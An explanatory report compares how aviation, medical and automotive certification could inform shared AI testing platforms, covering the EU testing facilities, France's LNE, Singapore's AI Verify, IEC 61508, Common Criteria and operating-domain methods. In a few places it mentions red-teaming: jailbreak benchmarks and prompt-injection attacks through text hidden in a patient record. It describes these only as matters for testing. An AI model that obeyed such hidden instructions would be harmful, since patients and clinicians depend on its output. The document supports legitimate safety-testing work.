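# Shared testing platforms for artificial intelligence across sectors: design choices and lessons from aviation, medical and automotive certification

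## What a shared AI testing platform is and how product certification works

A shared testing platform for artificial intelligence is a single set of methods, laboratories and rules for testing AI products from more than one sector, such as hospitals, vehicles and aircraft. Product safety law developed separately in aviation, medicine and road transport. Each sector has its own regulators, laboratories and view of how much evidence is enough, and for most of their history the sectors had few products in common. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply, have changed this because many companies build the same developer's model into products that different regulators oversee.

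The *base model* is the general-purpose model as its developer trained it, before anyone builds it into a product. The *AI product* is the complete system people use, made up of the model and the software, data sources, interface and instructions around it.

In a hypothetical example, one developer licenses the same base model to three companies. The first sells hospitals a tool that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary, a letter to the patient and the family doctor covering the diagnosis, medicines and follow-up. A hospital doctor checks and signs the draft. The second sells aircraft repair firms an assistant that searches the maintenance manual to answer mechanics' questions, such as how tightly to fasten a bolt. The third sells carmakers a voice assistant that explains warning lights to drivers.

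All three products share the base model's weaknesses, including a tendency to produce fluent statements that the document at hand doesn't support, but the consequences differ considerably. The hospital tool might leave a blood thinner off the list of medicines. The mechanic might get the figure for another variant of the aircraft, and the driver might be told it is fine to keep driving with the oil-pressure light showing red. A shared platform would test for this weakness in all three products using the same methods. Its value depends on how much of the resulting evidence medical and aviation regulators would both accept.

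### From requirement to certificate

Product approval follows roughly the same steps in every sector. It starts with a requirement, which states what the product must do or must never do. For the hospital tool, a requirement might be that the summary lists every medicine the patient goes home with, at the dose in the record. A test then produces a measurement. A laboratory gives the tool several hundred records with known correct answers and counts the omissions and wrong doses. In the assessment, someone with the authority to judge compares the measurement and any other evidence with the requirement. If the product passes, it gets a certificate. A useful certificate names the product's version and its *operating conditions*, meaning the users, tasks, places and circumstances that the approval covers. The last step is *post-market surveillance*, the collection of evidence about the product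 once it is in use, which can lead to a correction, a recall or the loss of the certificate.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Alp lists four purposes of testing aircraft: helping engineers develop a design, verifying that it works and is robust, demonstrating to an authority that it complies with the rules, and confirming that each finished unit matches the design. A maker can also show compliance by analysis, inspection, earlier findings or the architecture of the system, though Alp regards testing as the main method. Most benchmark scores that AI developers publish serve the first two purposes. They help a developer improve a model, but no authority has agreed in advance what score would be good enough for use in a hospital.

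A buyer cannot rely on a sound test result alone. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user needs to know the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in the result and how far the result applies in their own setting, because the same system may run on different data, in a different workflow and with more or less human oversight. For example, a discharge tool that did well on the records of one teaching hospital may not do as well on those of another hospital.

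*Certification* is a formal statement by a body other than the maker that a product meets stated requirements. *Accreditation* is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. The international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, and the one for bodies that certify products is ISO/IEC 17065. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The standards organisation BSI presents it as a way to ensure that these auditors have standardised competencies. A management system certificate covers how a company manages its AI work and does not show that any particular product is safe.

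In May 2026, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems, and it has since accredited a first batch. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the foundation as a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the state's media and technology regulator. Under the terms in the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts twelve months and means that a firm can competently carry out assessments within a documented scope. It does not certify that the AI systems the firm examines are free from risk, and the assessments do not cover later updates or faults that arise when a customer connects the system to other software. In everyday usage, "accreditation" has a looser meaning than in these definitions, and a document on accreditation schemes from Ofcom, the British communications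 regulator, applies the word to products as well.

### Who approves aircraft, medical devices and cars

An aircraft needs three approvals. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants all of them. In the EU, a central agency, EASA, approves designs and national authorities handle most of the rest. The type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer agrees with the authority on which rules apply and how it will show compliance with each, then spends several years supplying evidence from ground tests, flight tests, calculations and inspections. A production approval covers the factory and its ability to build aircraft that match the design. An airworthiness certificate covers each individual aircraft, which must match the approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. The authority therefore decides before the aircraft carries passengers, mostly using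 the manufacturer's evidence. The FAA also lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf, which drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The mechanic's assistant fits none of the three approvals because it is not part of the aircraft. An authority would encounter it, if at all, while overseeing the repair firm.

For medical devices, the depth of review depends on the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes and decides itself whether the devices it reviews can be sold. Makers can sell most class I devices, such as bandages, without prior review. For most class II devices, the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, often with laboratory tests and no clinical trial. Class III devices, such as heart valves, need a full approval, normally based on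 clinical studies. In the EU, which has no counterpart to the FDA for devices, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices hire a *notified body*, a usually private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body audits the maker's quality system, reviews the technical file and clinical evidence, and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker then declares conformity and applies the CE mark. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and monitor the market, with mixed success. One notified body had certified the French firm whose breast implants turned out to contain industrial silicone. Whether the discharge tool counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. A maker that sells it as a drafting aid has a better case for staying outside the rules than one that promises to catch dangerous drug combinations.

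Of the three sectors, cars have the largest difference between US and European certification. The United States uses *self-certification*, under which the manufacturer declares that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, fixes a label to it and starts selling. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale. Once vehicles are on the market, it buys some from dealers to test, investigates defects and can order recalls, relying partly on accidents and complaints. Europe uses *type approval*, under which an authority must approve a design before copies of it may be sold. The manufacturer presents a vehicle type to the authority of one EU state, a designated technical service tests representative vehicles or witnesses the tests, and the approval holds across the Union. The authority also checks that later production still matches the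 approved type. Approval before sale did not stop Volkswagen from selling diesel cars whose software recognised the emissions test. Both US and European rules prescribe the symbols and colours of many warning lights, but their drafters did not have the in-car assistant's spoken explanations in mind.

### The nearest existing platforms

Several public bodies already test AI from more than one sector, or support others who do. Their work is separate from that of government institutes that examine the most capable base models for dangerous abilities.

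The EU has spent the most. Its four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are networks of test sites where companies try out AI software and robots under realistic conditions. According to the European Commission, agrifoodTEF serves farming and food, TEF-Health serves healthcare, AI-MATTERS serves manufacturing, and CitCom.ai serves cities, including energy and mobility. They accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, roughly from a working prototype to a finished system. The four networks have sites in 16 member states. Each has a budget of €40–60 million, and together they have over €220 million, half of which the Commission says comes from its Digital Europe Programme. According to the OECD's register of AI policies, France counts PREVAIL as a fifth facility.

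Of the three invented products, only the hospital tool clearly fits one of the four facilities. The in-car assistant might fit at CitCom.ai, and none of the four specialises in aviation. The EU built these facilities sector by sector and added a coordinating project, CoordinaTEF, as a shared layer. According to Adra's *CoordinaTEF*, the project's main goal is to identify challenges the facilities have in common and keep them from duplicating work, which falls well short of a common test method. CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* (2026) includes the facilities' long-term future on the agenda for a joint meeting they planned for 18 November in Brussels.

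France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, comes closer to one laboratory for many sectors. It has worked on AI evaluation since 2008 and, by its own count, has done more than 1,500 evaluations, covering products such as air traffic management, voice assistants, video surveillance and medical devices. Its AI laboratory, LE.IA, tests robots and other machines in three settings. "Simulation" runs only the algorithm, in up to several million variations of a virtual environment. "Immersion" places the real robot inside a 300-degree projection, and motion capture feeds its movements back into the simulator, so battery life and on-board computing power affect the result. "Action" is a physical course with rough terrain, valves and handles to operate, and a climatic chamber. For speech and text, LNE uses software that compares a system's output with reference answers. The three invented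 products would need this part of the laboratory. LNE also coordinates the French partners in three TEFs, through which small European firms can get a discount on LNE's prices.

Singapore's AI Verify is mostly a checklist and a set of software tools. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 checks on safety, and a company answers each check with evidence such as an internal policy document. The technical tests are separate. The AI Verify toolkit tests conventional AI for fairness, explainability and robustness, while Project Moonshot tests applications built on language models with benchmark questions and hostile prompts. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* permits both self-assessment and independent testing with the toolkit.

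The foundation also runs a "sandbox" that pairs companies with specialist testers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out its rules, which are directly relevant to the invented example because the sandbox tests the finished application, not the base model. Testers have no common laboratory and work in their own computing environment or the customer's. Results stay confidential between tester and customer unless they choose otherwise. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes one that resembles the discharge tool. It is a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital consult on diagnosis, treatment and doses. Confidentiality probably makes it easier to recruit companies, but it also prevents a second hospital with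 a similar chatbot from seeing how the first one scored.

The United Kingdom has started with measurement. Its Centre for AI Measurement was officially launched on 10 November 2026 at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's metrology institute. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises methods for defining what a test measures, quantifying the uncertainty and making results repeatable and comparable. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a notice from the science and technology ministry, lists a contract worth £10.5 million before tax that runs from April 2026 to March 2030. That is nearly as much as the £11 million the OECD lists for the government's entire AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the centre is part of. The contract covers research, new evaluation tools, support for assurance firms and knowledge sharing, but gives the centre no role in approving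 products.

| Platform | What it tests | Who runs it | Funding | Legal force of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Testing and Experimentation Facilities, with CoordinaTEF | AI software and robots for food, health, manufacturing and cities | Four networks of partners; CoordinaTEF links them | Over €220 million, half from the Digital Europe Programme | None of their own; the facilities can support supervised trials under the AI Act |
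| LE.IA, France | AI software, robots and devices from many sectors | LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory | Fees for services, with EU-backed discounts for small firms | None of their own; reports can support a maker's case to a notified body |
| AI Verify, Singapore | Company practices, conventional AI and language-model applications | AI Verify Foundation, under the regulator IMDA | Free open-source tools; customers may pay outside testers | None; use is voluntary |
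| Centre for AI Measurement, UK | Mainly develops and checks test methods | NPL | £10.5 million before tax, over four years | None |

No regulator has to accept a result from any of the four. LNE offers the most direct route into a legal decision, because a maker can put its reports in the file that a notified body reviews. That route will matter more once the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies in full. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, gives December 2027 as the start date for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. A product that follows a "harmonised standard", a European technical standard published for the purpose, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the same update, only one such standard for AI had come out by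 October 2026, on quality management in companies that supply AI systems. Laboratories can already measure a good deal, but most of the official standards that would define which results suffice are unfinished.

Some products will stay outside the strictest rules whatever the standards contain. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains that AI has a safety function only where its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. A carmaker could rely on that wording if it offers the warning-light assistant as a convenience. This would be harder if it advertises the assistant as telling drivers when to stop, although a driver with no oil pressure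 faces the same danger in either case.

The European Commission plans to set up a secure testing platform for organisations in energy, transport, health, finance and public administration. The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 84*) also requires it to designate "Union AI testing support structures", which would run tests for and advise the authorities that police products already on the market. A 2024 pilot call, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024), asked for a validated set of test procedures and for training material for those authorities. EuroAccess (2024), a guide to EU funding, lists the call's budget as €1.5 million, less than one per cent of what the four TEFs received.

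## Dividing the work between a common core and the sectors

The builders of a shared platform have to decide early how much of the testing to share. They could give every AI product the same test, or let each sector keep its own regime, as most do today. A middle course is to give the sectors a common core of methods and let each add a *sector profile*, its own list of hazards, requirements and tests.

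The first argument for a single test is that all three products inherit the base model's weaknesses. If three laboratories work separately, each will pay to find the same fault, probably using methods whose results nobody can compare. The people testing the in-car assistant may never hear about a weakness found in the discharge tool. A single test would also cover products that do not clearly fall under any sector regulator, such as the maintenance assistant.

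The case for separate regimes is that sector regulators know their own hazards, often because of past disasters. Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, notes that safety standards tend to emerge one industry at a time after major accidents or scandals. The United States, for example, set up the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. These regulators have legal powers and staff who can understand the evidence. A general laboratory would have to acquire that knowledge, and a general test would have to apply the same pass mark to errors as different as a wrong dose and a misread warning light.

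Separate regimes can be slow to learn from each other. Boeing made the cockpits of its 757 and 767 so alike that a pilot trained on one could fly the other. Anderson contrasts these cockpits with two infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. Both pumps carry the same model name, but a nurse raises the dose by pressing "2" on one and "5" on the other. Aircraft makers had dealt with confusing controls decades earlier, and medical regulators could have learned from them.

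A common core with sector profiles is meant to combine the savings of the first approach with the expertise of the second. But somebody must decide what belongs in the core and what belongs in the profiles, and keep the two consistent. Engineers have tried this approach twice on a large scale, for industrial control systems and for IT security.

### IEC 61508 and its sector standards

IEC 61508 is a general standard for *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. One such system is a sensor and valve that shut off the gas when a boiler overheats. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), one of the standard's major objectives is to help committees write standards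 for particular products and sectors.

The core is a life cycle that runs from the first concept to decommissioning. The maker analyses the hazards, works out what each safety function has to achieve, builds the system, validates it and controls later changes. Separate parts of the standard add definitions, guidance, and requirements for hardware and software. The standard also defines safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a safety function must be. It leaves the choice of level to the sector committees because they know the application.

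Committees that write sector standards are supposed to use the general standard, IEC 61508, wherever it applies, but its requirements take effect in a sector standard only if that standard includes or refers to them. Where no sector standard exists, makers can apply IEC 61508 directly.

The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, derived IEC 61511 from the general standard, and machinery has IEC 62061. Course slides from the University of Pisa describe ISO 26262, for cars, and EN 50128, for railway software, as adaptations for their sectors. Aviation has its own documents, such as DO-254 for complex electronic hardware. Medicine is a partial exception. The 2010 edition of the general standard does not apply to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series, although EE World's *What's the difference between IEC 61508 and 61511* counts a standard for medical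 device software among the adaptations. Of the three sectors in the invented example, only road vehicles clearly adopted the common core. Sectors with mature regimes of their own had less reason to join, and designers of an AI platform should expect the same reluctance.

The sectors that did join share a vocabulary, a way of working and some components. The consultancy Gofore explains in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) that companies can reuse components built to the standard in different sectors, often after an outside assessment. The standard does much less to provide common tests. IEC accepts that nobody can, in general, put a probability on *systematic* failures, which arise from mistakes in design and not from wear or chance. A maker may still claim to have reached the numerical target if it has met all the standard's requirements. For conventional software, this amounts to claiming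 that it was developed carefully. A language model's unsupported statements also come from the way the model was built, but its developer usually can't trace them to a particular mistake. A platform for AI would therefore have to share tests as well as procedures.

The lack of coordination caused the most visible trouble in machinery. Designers of simpler machines mainly use ISO 13849, which grades systems by "performance level". IEC 62061 covers more complicated machines and uses safety integrity levels. In *Standards delayed, but expect changes to global machine safety in coming years*, Jones describes confusion about when a component rated on one scale could go into a system rated on the other. Jones led the group responsible for IEC 62061 and worked for a supplier of industrial controls. A merged standard was due in 2017, but the project ended in October 2015 because the ISO committee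 could not reconcile the differences by its deadline.

The merger failed, but according to Panel Builder US's *Pilz* (2023), the discussions prompted revisions of both standards, including a new method for setting the required safety level. IEC also aligned the definitions in the 2021 edition of IEC 62061 with those of the general standard, eleven years after the general standard was revised. Jones considers the two standards valuable despite the confusion, and reports that many large companies apply them at all their sites. The process industry has a simpler arrangement. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* notes that one IEC subcommittee looks after both the industry's standard and the general one, so the same people are responsible when the two diverge.

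The core has also changed slowly. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the association expects publication in early 2027, about 17 years after the second. IEC's summary of the changes (2026) includes a clarification about artificial intelligence, but the related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis and refer to guidance elsewhere. Unlike definitions and procedures, tests for language models can't go 17 years without revision, so a shared AI platform would need to update its tests on a separate and much faster schedule.

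### Common Criteria and its protection profiles

Common Criteria, a general scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has a more detailed method for fitting a common core to different products. From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency evaluated computers under rules known as the Orange Book. Evaluations could take two or three years, and Anderson remarks that the approved products were always obsolete. European countries had their own scheme, and in the mid-1990s the United States and its allies agreed to replace both with Common Criteria, which later became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. According to its introduction, the standard is meant to make the results of independent evaluations comparable.

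The common core consists of a catalogue of requirements, an evaluation method and seven assurance levels. The lowest level requires only functional testing, and the highest requires the developer to verify the design by mathematical proof. A *protection profile* selects the requirements for one type of product, such as smartcards, operating systems or voting machines. It lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings, the security objectives and the requirements that follow from them. Tables link each threat to the objectives that control it. The maker applies the profile to its product in a document called a *security target*. A laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

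A profile for discharge-summary tools could follow the same pattern. One threat would be a patient record that gives two different doses of the same medicine. The objective would be for the tool to show the doctor the conflict and not to choose a dose itself. A laboratory would test this by planting conflicting doses in records. The profile would probably also assume that a doctor reads every draft before signing it. If busy doctors only glance at the drafts, patients can go home with the wrong dose even when the tool satisfies the whole profile.

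Common Criteria has run into this problem. European rules on electronic signatures encouraged the use of certified smartcards, but evaluators left out the computer that tells the card what to sign. Malicious software on the computer can therefore obtain a valid signature on a document the user never saw. Anderson attributes many such gaps to the firms that sponsor the profiles. A vendor might have the start-up code evaluated but leave out most of the operating system. A 1999 profile for cash dispensers expressly left out a security policy. Sponsors can also deliberately make a profile too demanding. According to Anderson, smartcard makers pressed for a requirement to keep development computers off the internet because it would raise the costs of rival products.

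Cost is the most common complaint. Anderson estimates that a start-up selling devices that store cryptographic keys needs several million euros and several years to get through the process. In an interview with Daly (2026), Jon Rolf, who until recently ran the US scheme, puts the cost of keeping a vendor's products certified lower, at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and perhaps more than a million. The expense is harder for mobile phone makers to plan for because they release new products every six months or so. The United Kingdom withdrew in 2019.

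Even Anderson, a severe critic of the scheme, allows that it has had some success with smartcards and similar products, where law or industry rules require a certificate. Rolf defends it more broadly. He told Daly that in many cases evaluators found flaws and the maker removed them. The two accounts are compatible, because an evaluation can lead makers to fix real defects within its scope while the larger danger lies outside it.

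From 2015 the scheme used *collaborative protection profiles* to try to reduce the gaming. Companies in an industry develop one profile for each type of product, with input from government and academics. Anderson was unimpressed with the results, arguing that vendors outside Europe now control the process. He gives the example of fax machines certified as secure that do not encrypt faxes. In his view, bringing more companies into the drafting did not give enough influence to the people who would bear the losses. For the discharge tool, those people are patients and the hospitals responsible for their care.

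### The argument from genome editing and nanoscience

Alp's paper on aircraft testing was one of eight case studies that Microsoft commissioned from outside experts for a 2025 study of what AI testers could learn from other fields. The case studies covered civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI then drew lessons for AI from them.

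The experts agreed that every testing regime must make trade-offs among goals such as safety, speed and innovation. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict tests before use, which give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where conditions change constantly, tests are used more to inform people about risks than to trigger enforcement. The experts also warned that early design choices are hard to reverse. The boundary between the common core and the sector profiles is probably one of those choices, since laboratories and companies will build their procedures around it.

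Genome editing and nanoscience, both general techniques with many applications, offer the lesson most relevant to a shared platform. Microsoft concludes from them that risk thresholds are difficult to set in the abstract, and that risks become easier to assess once someone applies the technique to a particular use. If this holds for AI, a laboratory can't judge a base model safe for hospitals, aircraft and cars all at once.

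Alta Charo, a law professor and co-author of the genome-editing case study, explains the reasoning in an episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. She distinguishes a *hazard*, something that can go wrong, from a *risk*, which also depends on how likely the hazard is to cause harm. Editing a gene can accidentally alter another part of the genome. This hazard comes from the technique, but how much it matters depends on the application. It matters more when the change to a patient is lifelong, and less when the work involves a familiar organism that never leaves the laboratory. In the 1980s the United States decided to fold biotechnology into its existing rules for areas such as drugs, food and the environment, and Charo says it regulates the things that use genome editing rather than genome editing itself.

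She notes, however, that universities have biosafety committees that review research with modern biotechnology whatever its eventual purpose, so the system does contain a check on the technique. She also notes that regulation by use left gaps. It was unclear, for example, whether a mosquito edited so that it no longer transmits dengue fever was an animal drug, a pest or a public health measure. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture took some time to agree on how to share responsibility. The maintenance assistant could fall into a similar gap.

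Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it sells access to general-purpose AI, and a focus on particular uses tends to move responsibility from model suppliers to the companies that build products with their models. Daniel Kluttz, a manager in its Office of Responsible AI, called Charo's comments "music to my ears". Microsoft's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the company also recommends testing both models and finished systems. Charo's distinction even supports a substantial common core, because laboratories can measure a hazard such as unsupported statements with a common method, and each sector can then judge the risk in its own products.

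### A test environment assembled for each product

A European project has begun to build software for this kind of division. By August 2027, every EU member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision and guidance before putting them on the market. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for the technical tests in these sandboxes.

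They derived 11 requirements in three stages. They started with Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act, which govern the sandboxes. Under these articles, the EU's AI Office is expected to collect findings from every sandbox. They then consulted national authorities and EU initiatives, including the sector-based testing facilities. Finally, they refined the list after serving as testers in a pilot sandbox.

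| Requirement | What the test environment must provide |
|---|---|
| Customisability | Tests, measures and thresholds that fit each product |
| Compatibility with outside tools | A way to run different tools and combine their results |
| Tailored dashboards | Different views for officials, testers, lawyers and product managers |
| Open-source core | Code that outsiders can inspect |
| Plug-in architecture | A stable way for others to add sector tests |
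| Portability | The same outputs whether it runs centrally or on the company's own computers |
| Role-based access | Limits on what each party can see and do |
| Automated reports | Versions for different readers, drawn from the same evidence |
| Audit trail | A log that exposes later tampering |
| Shared data model | One machine-readable format for all results |
| Cybersecurity | Protection for the AI system, test data and evidence |

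Buscemi and colleagues reject a single fixed environment mainly because participants need customisability, tailored dashboards and portability. A standard set of tests would suit only some sectors. Roles in an assessment also differ between organisations, and a hospital that can't let patient data leave its control could not use a central facility. A fixed environment could meet these needs only by serving fewer sectors or by offering only what every participant can accept. The team does not claim that its design is the only alternative.

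The design keeps two components stable: the shared data model and a catalogue with a programming interface through which outsiders can add tests. Organisations can replace any other component as long as the replacement works with these two. This core prescribes less than IEC 61508 about how companies should develop a product, but it specifies in much more detail how they should record a test result.

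No existing tool met all the requirements in the team's comparison. AI Verify, from Singapore, came closest in purpose, but the team found no documented way to combine its results with those of arbitrary outside tools. The team gave its lowest rating on this point to HELM, a broad set of language-model benchmarks, and COMPL-AI, which turns the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks. PARMA, a general blueprint for assessments with several parties, has a suitable structure, but adopters must supply the software themselves. MLflow, which records machine-learning experiments, was made for a single development project, and people write model cards by hand. The team wrote the requirements and built a competing tool, so its ratings are more useful for describing gaps than for ranking the tools.

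The pilot is a small example of using a common test alongside a specialised one. An Italian start-up had built an assistant that helps companies write data protection impact assessments, the reports that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. The testers reused a public benchmark, StrongReject, without changes to measure resistance to hostile prompts, but they had to write a new test of how well the assistant completed the assessments with different models and in different languages. Both sets of results fitted the shared data model as it was. The first hostile-prompt run revealed a notable weakness, and a second run showed improvement after the developers added safeguards. Technical, legal and subject experts still interpreted the same results differently, which a common format can't prevent.

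The pilot covered one product and used only the parts of the software that combine and report results. The catalogue had ten tests at the time, for language models and conventional machine learning, and the team has not shown that the data model works for specialised fields. The software also uses a language model to draft each product description that guides the choice of tests. The language model sometimes assigned a product to the wrong sector, and a user had to correct it.

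The choice of tests raises the same difficulty as vendor-sponsored protection profiles. In the pilot's design, a tester selects the tests in consultation with the company, which can make its product look better by getting some left out. Buscemi and colleagues record the selection in the final report, so that the authority can see what wasn't tested, and let the authority demand a minimum set of tests. They leave open who should have the final say. A published sector profile would settle much of the selection in advance, provided the company doesn't write it.

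### Which tests the three products can share

In the invented example, the common core could supply complete tests for some weaknesses and only a method for others. The following table shows one possible division.

| What the laboratory tests | Supplied by the common core | Supplied by the sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hostile prompts | A shared set of attacks and the scoring rules | Attacks through sector documents, such as text hidden in a patient record |
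| Unsupported statements | A method for checking each statement against its source | Patient records, maintenance manuals and owner's handbooks with known correct answers |
| Questions the source can't answer | A scoring rule that rewards admitting the gap | Realistic questions from doctors, mechanics and drivers |
| Consistency | Rules for repeating and rewording questions | The wording and abbreviations that users really use |
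| Missing medicines and wrong doses | The format for reporting results | The full test, for the hospital tool |
| Figures for the wrong aircraft variant or an outdated manual | The format for reporting results | The full test, for the maintenance assistant |
| Speech in a noisy car, distraction and advice on when to stop | The format for reporting results | The full test, for the in-car assistant |
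| Pass marks | None | A limit for each hazard |

Only the set of hostile prompts could go from one product to the next almost unchanged. The tests for unsupported statements, unanswerable questions and consistency share a method but need new material for each sector, and preparing that material may well cost more than running the tests. A shared platform will therefore probably save less than the common base model suggests. It may help more by giving regulators in different sectors, such as hospitals and vehicles, the same definition of "unsupported statement".

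Even when two products get the same score, the consequences differ, and the score alone doesn't show which product is more dangerous. Suppose that, under the common method, 2 per cent of each product's statements have no support in the source. If a discharge summary contains 30 statements and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsupported statement is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. For a spoken answer with two statements, it is about 4 per cent. The hospital tool looks much worse on this measure, but a doctor can correct the summary before the patient sees it. The driver gets the answer directly and may act on it within seconds.

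Each sector will have to write a profile that takes such differences into account. Hospital doctors, pharmacists and the medical regulator could write the one for discharge tools, with makers contributing technical knowledge but not deciding the scope. No aviation approval covers the maintenance assistant, but IEC 61508 suggests an interim solution, since it allows makers to use the general standard where no sector standard exists. A laboratory could test the assistant against the common core alone and state on the certificate that it did not examine hazards specific to aircraft maintenance. A repair firm would then know that nobody had checked whether the assistant gives the correct torque for the aircraft being repaired.

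## Defining the system being tested and the conditions it is tested for

A certificate helps a repair firm only if the firm can tell whether its copy of the maintenance assistant is the version the laboratory tested. This is harder for an AI product than for a torque wrench, because the product can change without the firm doing anything. The base model's developer may replace it with a newer one under the same name, or the company that sells the assistant may reword the hidden instructions that tell the model how to answer. Either change can alter the error rate, and the only way to find out by how much is to run the tests again.

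A product can also fail while every component stays the same. Suppose a hospital's record system strikes through the names of medicines a patient has stopped taking, and the formatting disappears when the record passes to the discharge tool. The tool receives a plain list and copies the stopped medicines into the summary. Laboratory tests would miss this error if the test records came from a hospital that keeps stopped medicines in a separate table. The certificate therefore needs to specify operating conditions as well as the version.

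### Type design, intended use and operational design domain

Aviation has the strictest definition of the product itself. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the online text of the US rules, defines an aircraft's *type design* to include the drawings and specifications that set out its configuration, information on dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes, and the airworthiness limitations. The type design also includes any other data that inspectors need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. Once a manufacturer has shown that a test aircraft matches the design, it may not change the aircraft before the FAA tests it, unless the FAA agrees. The type certificate also covers the operating limitations, so the aircraft is approved only for use within them.

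The equivalent for the discharge tool would be a list identifying the exact model file, the instructions, the settings and the software that fetches the record. A laboratory can identify a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. But if the model runs on its developer's own servers, neither the laboratory nor the tool's maker can calculate the hash, and they have to rely on the developer's promise to keep that version unchanged.

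Medical regulators start from a device's purpose. EU law defines the *intended purpose* by what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The FDA uses the term *intended use* and also requires "indications for use", which describe the condition and the patients. A maker cannot claim that a device with a new intended use is substantially equivalent to the older one. These statements work well for excluding patients and tasks. If the discharge tool's maker specifies adults on general wards, the evidence does not extend to children, whose doses often depend on weight. But that wording would not have excluded the hospital with the struck-through medicines.

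Automated driving uses the concept of an *operational design domain*. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the specific conditions under which the system is expected to function, such as restrictions on environment, location and time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, in daylight and without snow. The vehicle also needs to detect when it is leaving the domain, so that it can stop or hand over control. EASA has extended the concept to any AI-based system in aviation.

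UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted rules for automated driving systems, under which manufacturers must supply evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle security company Autocrypt, explains that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its defined domain. A manufacturer can therefore make the requirement easier to meet by choosing a narrower domain. The regulation for countries that use type approval is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

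The in-car assistant doesn't drive, so these rules don't apply to it. Its maker could still borrow the method and list the car models, languages, noise levels and warning lights it has tested the assistant with. The interaction between conditions is usually the difficult part of such a list. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed. The discharge tool might likewise work on long records and on scanned pages separately, but fail on long scanned records.

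### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts normally write the operational design domain early in development. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, calculate it afterwards from recorded operating data. Each recorded situation is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as altitude and speed. Around each point xᵢ the method places a bell-shaped function,

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

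which equals 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ determines how quickly it falls in each direction, and the method sets it from the spacing between neighbouring points. The functions are then combined into a single score for any new situation x:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

For example, if two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A situation is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the team holds back some valid records and decides what share of future valid situations the method may wrongly exclude, such as 10 per cent. If engineers already know that certain situations are outside the domain, the method narrows the bells that reach them.

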